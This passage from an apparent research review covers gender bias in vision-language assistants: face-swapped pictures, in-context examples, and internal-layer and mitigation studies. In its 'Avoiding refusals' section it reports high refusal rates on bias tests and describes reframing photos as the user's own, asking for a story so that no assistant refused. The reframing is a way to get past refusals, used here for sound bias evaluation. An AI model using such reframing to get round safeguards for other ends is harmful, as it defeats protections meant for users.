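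Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's answers on their pictures, in which only the face changed, with its answers on VisBias, a set of ordinary photographs. The distributions of answers for men and women differed less on their pictures. This fits the earlier evidence that clothes and settings contribute to measured gender bias, but the two sets contain different photographs, so the comparison doesn't show how much clothes and settings contribute.

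### Avoiding refusals

Many assistants now refuse to guess a stranger's job or income. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) tried prompts from four bias tests. GPT-5 refused between 49% and 97% of them, depending on the test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused between 81% and 100%. A bias score based on the remaining answers would be of little use for judging the model.

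Instead, the researchers presented the photograph as a picture of the user and asked for something unrelated. In the main task, they began the prompt with "I've attached my photo" and requested a short story about an imaginary person, including that person's job, education and personality. No assistant refused. The researchers used 500 FairFace portraits for each gender and had another language model list the characters' attributes.

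For a given job, let p be the share of its appearances that came in stories for male users. With two genders, the score works out as

100 × 2 × |p − 0.5|

so a job that goes to male users 70% of the time scores 40. The overall score averages jobs with four other attributes, such as the field of study. All 20 assistants in the study had scores above zero:

| Assistant | Gender score for jobs | Gender score overall |
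|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.9 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.6 | 14.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0 | 21.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 35.0 | 21.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.3 | 26.3 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 71.7 | 48.0 |

The jobs follow familiar gender stereotypes. GPT-4o, for instance, wrote stories about mechanics for male users and nurses for female users. The size of the scores is harder to interpret, because a job that appears in only one story scores 100 even if the assistant is unbiased, and every job has equal weight in the average. An assistant that uses many unusual jobs could therefore score higher than one that repeats a few.

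The stories may also reflect the character's gender more than the user's. The prompt requires each story to state the character's gender, and Hirota and colleagues treat matching it to the user's as harmless personalisation. But if an assistant writes about a woman because the user is a woman, and then makes her a nurse, the stereotype could come entirely from the language model. The image encoder would only have recognised the user's gender correctly. Comparing only stories whose characters have the same gender would separate the effect of the user's gender from that of the character's.

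### Examples in the prompt

Users can also shift an assistant's gender bias without changing the model. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) put up to eight example pictures in the prompt, each with its correct text. They tested six openly available assistants on captions and pronouns, and three of them on questions about pictures.

In the pronoun task, the assistant had to choose "his" or "her" in phrases such as "the doctor and his stethoscope" for a photograph of one person at work. Without examples, MiniCPM-o 2.6 had an error rate 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. After eight examples that all showed women, its error rate was 27.2 points higher for men. Examples of men generally had the opposite effect on the assistants. The same pattern appeared in captions, where the gaps without examples were below two points.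 It did not appear in question answering.

Choosing examples by CLIP similarity didn't reduce the bias. For captioning, Xiang and colleagues drew the examples from a pool with twice as many men as women, so the selected examples were imbalanced too. Replacing the example photographs with generated pictures, while keeping their captions, reduced the bias in most assistants.

An assistant that has just read "her" eight times may repeat it whatever the occupation. The experiment therefore shows more about how easily context changes an assistant's gender errors than about stereotypes. Assistants of this type usually encode each picture separately, so the examples don't alter the vector of the test photograph. The reversal in MiniCPM must therefore have happened after the image encoder.

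### Image encoder or language model

Hirota and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an assistant that accepts images, with Qwen2.5-7B, a similar text-only model. They told the text-only model the user's gender in words, for example "I'm a woman", and asked it for the same kind of story. Its gender score was 21.4, compared with 27.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a photograph. A language model can therefore produce most of this score without an image encoder. The researchers suggest that training on pictures may add some bias, or that a photograph triggers existing bias more effectively than a sentence does.

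In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhipeng Zhao, Wenxu Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the internal values of eight assistants. They asked two questions about each photograph, "Is there a male doctor in the photo?" and the same question with "female". They then repeated one question, mixing into a single layer some of the values it had produced for the other question, and measured how much the answer changed. In most of the assistants, the language model's layers had the largest effects. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, the last of these layers accounted for 65% of the difference between the answers to the two questions on one photograph collection, and layers in the image encoder accounted for about 34%.

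The second figure is puzzling because LLaVA's image encoder receives the picture but not the question. Changing a word in the question shouldn't change the encoder's values, so blending them should have no effect. The total difference isn't a clean measure of bias either, because the right answer is "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Zhipeng Zhao and colleagues caution that the method shows where a replacement changes the output, not "how bias arises".

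Methods for reducing bias provide indirect evidence. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, find a gender direction in an assistant's image vectors and use it to make a second version of each picture's vectors, shifted toward the other gender. The assistant then combines the word probabilities from both versions, which lowered gender bias on a test of occupations by 61% on average. The gender information in the image vectors therefore affects the output, but the language model could still be what links it to particular jobs.

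The remedy in *ViD*, by Zhipeng Zhao, Zhaoqiang Wei and colleagues (2026), instead makes the text rely more on the picture. It raised LLaVA's score for gender in descriptions of COCO photographs from 0.67 to nearly 1, the best possible value. This result would fit the paper's explanation that the image encoder had supplied the right gender and the language model had overridden it, but the paper describes its causal model as a heuristic.

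The experiment by Ramos and colleagues is still the closest to a direct test. They changed the image encoder, kept the language model the same, and found no consistent effect on the assistants' bias, though they tested only ten encoders and one language model. None of these 2026 studies changed only the image encoder.
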